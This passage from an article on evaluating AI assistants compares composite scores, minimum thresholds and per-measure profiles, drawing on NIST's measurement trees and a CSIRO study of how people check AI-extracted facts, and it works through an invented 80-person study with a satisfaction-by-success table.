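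Some of that change probably reflects real differences between the two versions. Nearly all the tasks also succeeded, so success varied too little to explain much about satisfaction. But satisfaction can also depend on things the formula leaves out. *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus* (Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues) found that success and costs alone did not predict satisfaction well in conversations with human librarians. Predictions improved somewhat when the researchers also counted how often the two people talked over each other outside the task, which they took as a sign of rapport.

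### Setting minimums

If a hospital decides that high satisfaction can't make up for wrong answers, it can set a minimum for each measure, such as 85% task success and 60% satisfaction. Both invented assistants fail, the better-liked one on task success and the more accurate one on satisfaction, so the hospital also learns what each would have to improve. Similarly, the OECD says that economic performance and social cohesion shouldn't be averaged if a gain in the first can't make up for a loss in the second.

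Setting minimums doesn't rank the assistants that pass, so a buyer can set a minimum task success rate and then choose the assistant that users like best among those that meet it.

The drawback of minimums is that an assistant near the line can easily pass or fail by chance. An assistant with a true success rate of 80% would reach a minimum of 85% in a test with 40 people about 29% of the time. Adding minimums also makes a good assistant more likely to fail. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 73% chance of passing all three. Where errors are dangerous, a careful buyer would ask for the whole confidence interval to be above the minimum, which takes a larger test.

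A minimum trust score makes little sense, because an assistant can reach it by seeming better than it is. A maximum for overreliance would be more useful.

### Reporting a profile

The table of the two invented assistants is already a profile, since it gives each measure separately. Readers can see from it that the assistant users liked was not accurate. But a profile doesn't determine which assistant to buy, and a seller can quote only the result that looks best.

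In *Branching Out* (2025), Greenberg, Hall and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to keep the convenience of an overall score without hiding its parts. Their "measurement trees" show the overall score at the top and the scores that produced it underneath. In a pilot, they scored AI systems for risk from 0 to 10. The overall score was the highest of three scores, which came from scripted tests, from people trying to make the system fail, and from ordinary users' sessions.

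A meal-planning assistant's three risk scores were 6.30, 3.39 and 2.80. Its overall risk was the highest of these, 6.30, whereas the average, 4.16, would have made it look much safer. Using the highest score stops good results from cancelling out a bad one, but it also gives a lot of influence to a result that may be partly chance. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high score came from small samples.

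The lower branches also help explain why users and experts disagreed. Users' own answers gave a risk of 2.03, while experts rated the scripted tests at 6.30. The published scores imply that when the experts read ordinary users' sessions, they rated the risk at about 3.6. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from differences between the scripted tests and what users did. Users may also have missed faults that the experts saw, and the two groups answered different questions.

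*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that the full pilot covered seven applications from five organisations. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

### For and against a single number

The best practical argument for a single number is that people have to make a single decision. A company comparing two assistants will weigh accuracy against popularity whether or not it writes down the weights, and publishing a formula at least lets others object to those weights. Fixing the formula before the test also prevents the company from picking the most flattering measure afterwards. Averaging several measures of the same thing also reduces random error. Sauro compares the composite score to the abstract of a long paper, since readers can still look up the details.

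However, readers often see only the abstract. The OECD warns that a composite "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions" if its construction isn't transparent, and that it invites simplistic conclusions. Readers can't tell from scores of 78 and 65 that the two invented assistants need opposite repairs.

A composite score is safest when its component measures rise and fall together, as completion and satisfaction did to some extent in Sauro and Kindlund's accounting tests (a correlation of 0.45). It is least justified for assistants that summarise or advise, because users often can't see the assistant's errors. A company can still use a composite to follow one assistant over time if it reports the separate measures alongside, but should not use it to decide whether the assistant is accurate enough to release.

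### An invented study with 80 people

Even a full profile can leave out something important. Suppose a company randomly assigns 40 people to do a task with its assistant and 40 to do it without. Of those with the assistant, 26 succeed (65%) and 34 say they are satisfied (85%). Of those without it, 22 succeed (55%).

An evaluator who saw only the 85% satisfaction rate would probably release the assistant. If they saw only the 65% task success rate, they would worry that a third of users fail, without knowing that even more people fail when they work alone. The success rate is 10 points higher with the assistant, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +31 points, so the assistant could also be making people worse at the task. Averaging the satisfaction and success rates gives 75%, which doesn't show how many users fail or whether the assistant helps them.

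None of these figures shows whether the satisfied people were the successful ones. Since 14 assistant users failed and only 6 were not satisfied, at least 8 people must have been satisfied after failing, but it could be all 14. To find out, the company has to match each person's answer with that person's result:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 23 | 11 | 34 |
| Not satisfied | 3 | 3 | 6 |
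| Total | 26 | 14 | 40 |

Of the 34 satisfied users, 11 failed the task (32%), compared with 14 of all 40 users (35%). Knowing that a user is satisfied therefore barely helps the company predict whether the task went well. If only 8 satisfied users had failed, the overall satisfaction and success rates would have been unchanged, but all 6 dissatisfied users would have failed, and dissatisfaction would have been a reliable sign of failure.

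The table also shows that a team following up only on complaints would talk to six people, three of whom had succeeded, and would miss 11 of the 14 failures. Outside the test, users like these 11 matter most, because they have a wrong result and no reason to check it.

A sample of 40 people is still weak evidence about users in general. The correlation between satisfaction and success is 0.13, with a confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.43. The company would need several hundred people per group to detect a 10-point difference reliably. It should also ask the control group how satisfied they were. If 34 of them were satisfied too, the assistant has not made people any more satisfied.

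### Checking an AI's answers

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied what helps people check facts that an AI has extracted from a document. They measured trust, workload, usefulness and accuracy in the same experiment.

The 162 participants, all in the United States, checked 15 AI answers about three popular-science articles on endangered animals and marked each answer as correct or incorrect. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had replaced correct answers with plausible false ones. For help, one group of participants had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third had another AI's explanation of the answer.

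| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own judgement (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Workload (0–20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Usefulness of the help (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

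A team that looked at speed, trust, workload and usefulness would choose the AI explanations. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so they wouldn't have stopped it. But people with AI explanations were much worse at spotting wrong answers. The accuracy and acceptance rates imply roughly these figures:

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
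| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |

Overall accuracy hid this because the explanations led people to accept nearly every answer, which was the right choice for the 70% that were correct. The result also depends on how many wrong answers the researchers included. If people kept behaving the same way, the explanations would give the best overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about 18% of the time, even though people would still accept most of the wrong answers.

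Confidence was almost the same in all three groups, so it could not serve as a warning. People who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57. But Irons and colleagues asked about trust only at the end, so people may have decided the AI was good because they had accepted many of its answers. People trusted the explanations no more than the article or the paragraphs. But the explanations did raise trust in the AI whose answers people were checking, an effect that a vague question about "the system" could have missed.

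The experiment's design put AI explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, though some of its explanations still included objections. Participants read that the model would check whether the answer was correct. A model instructed to give arguments for and against each answer might do less harm. The results may also overstate how careful people are, because the researchers excluded articles for which participants had barely opened the help.

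### Designing a combined study

Irons and colleagues could compare trust with acceptance because they had both measures for each person. Many companies can't do this because their surveys are anonymous and they store task results separately. Putting the same random code on both records is enough to link them without using names.

Asking for ratings after each task is better than asking only at the end, because the tester can then see which failed tasks a person was satisfied with. Two or three questions are enough, and asking about trust seems to have little effect on what people do next. If users can't tell whether the work is correct, the tester can show them whether it is and then ask again to find out how much of their satisfaction came from not knowing.

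Testers also need to decide what counts as success before they see any results. If five of the assistant users' failures and one of the control group's in the invented study were nearly right, counting them as successes would raise the difference from 10 points to 20 and move the interval to about 0 to 40. Graders should therefore work from a written rule, without knowing who used the assistant or how satisfied anyone was. The team should also name its main measure in advance, because with five independent measures and no real effects, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look significant.

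The tasks must include some that the assistant gets wrong. If it errs on 5% of tasks, 40 people doing ten tasks each will meet only about 20 errors between them, too few to measure how often people catch one. Researchers can plant more, as Irons and colleagues did, provided they tell participants afterwards. They should report results separately for right and wrong answers. If people accept a share h of right answers and catch a share d of wrong ones, and the assistant is wrong at a rate e in ordinary use, the expected accuracy is

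(1 − e) × h + e × d

This is only an estimate, because people who meet fewer errors may also become less watchful.

Finally, some conflicts need interviews to explain them. People given three paragraphs accepted only 65% of answers, although 70% were right. Irons and colleagues suggest that people rejected answers when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm them, but without interviews they say they can only speculate.

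In the invented study, the company should interview the 11 people who were satisfied but failed and the three who succeeded but were not satisfied. It should ask them what they checked, and only then tell them whether they were right, because people who know the outcome may falsely remember having had doubts. Some of the 11 may not have noticed the error, in which case the assistant's answers need to be easier to check. Others may have noticed it and not cared, perhaps because they only wanted a rough draft. The success criterion may need changing for them.
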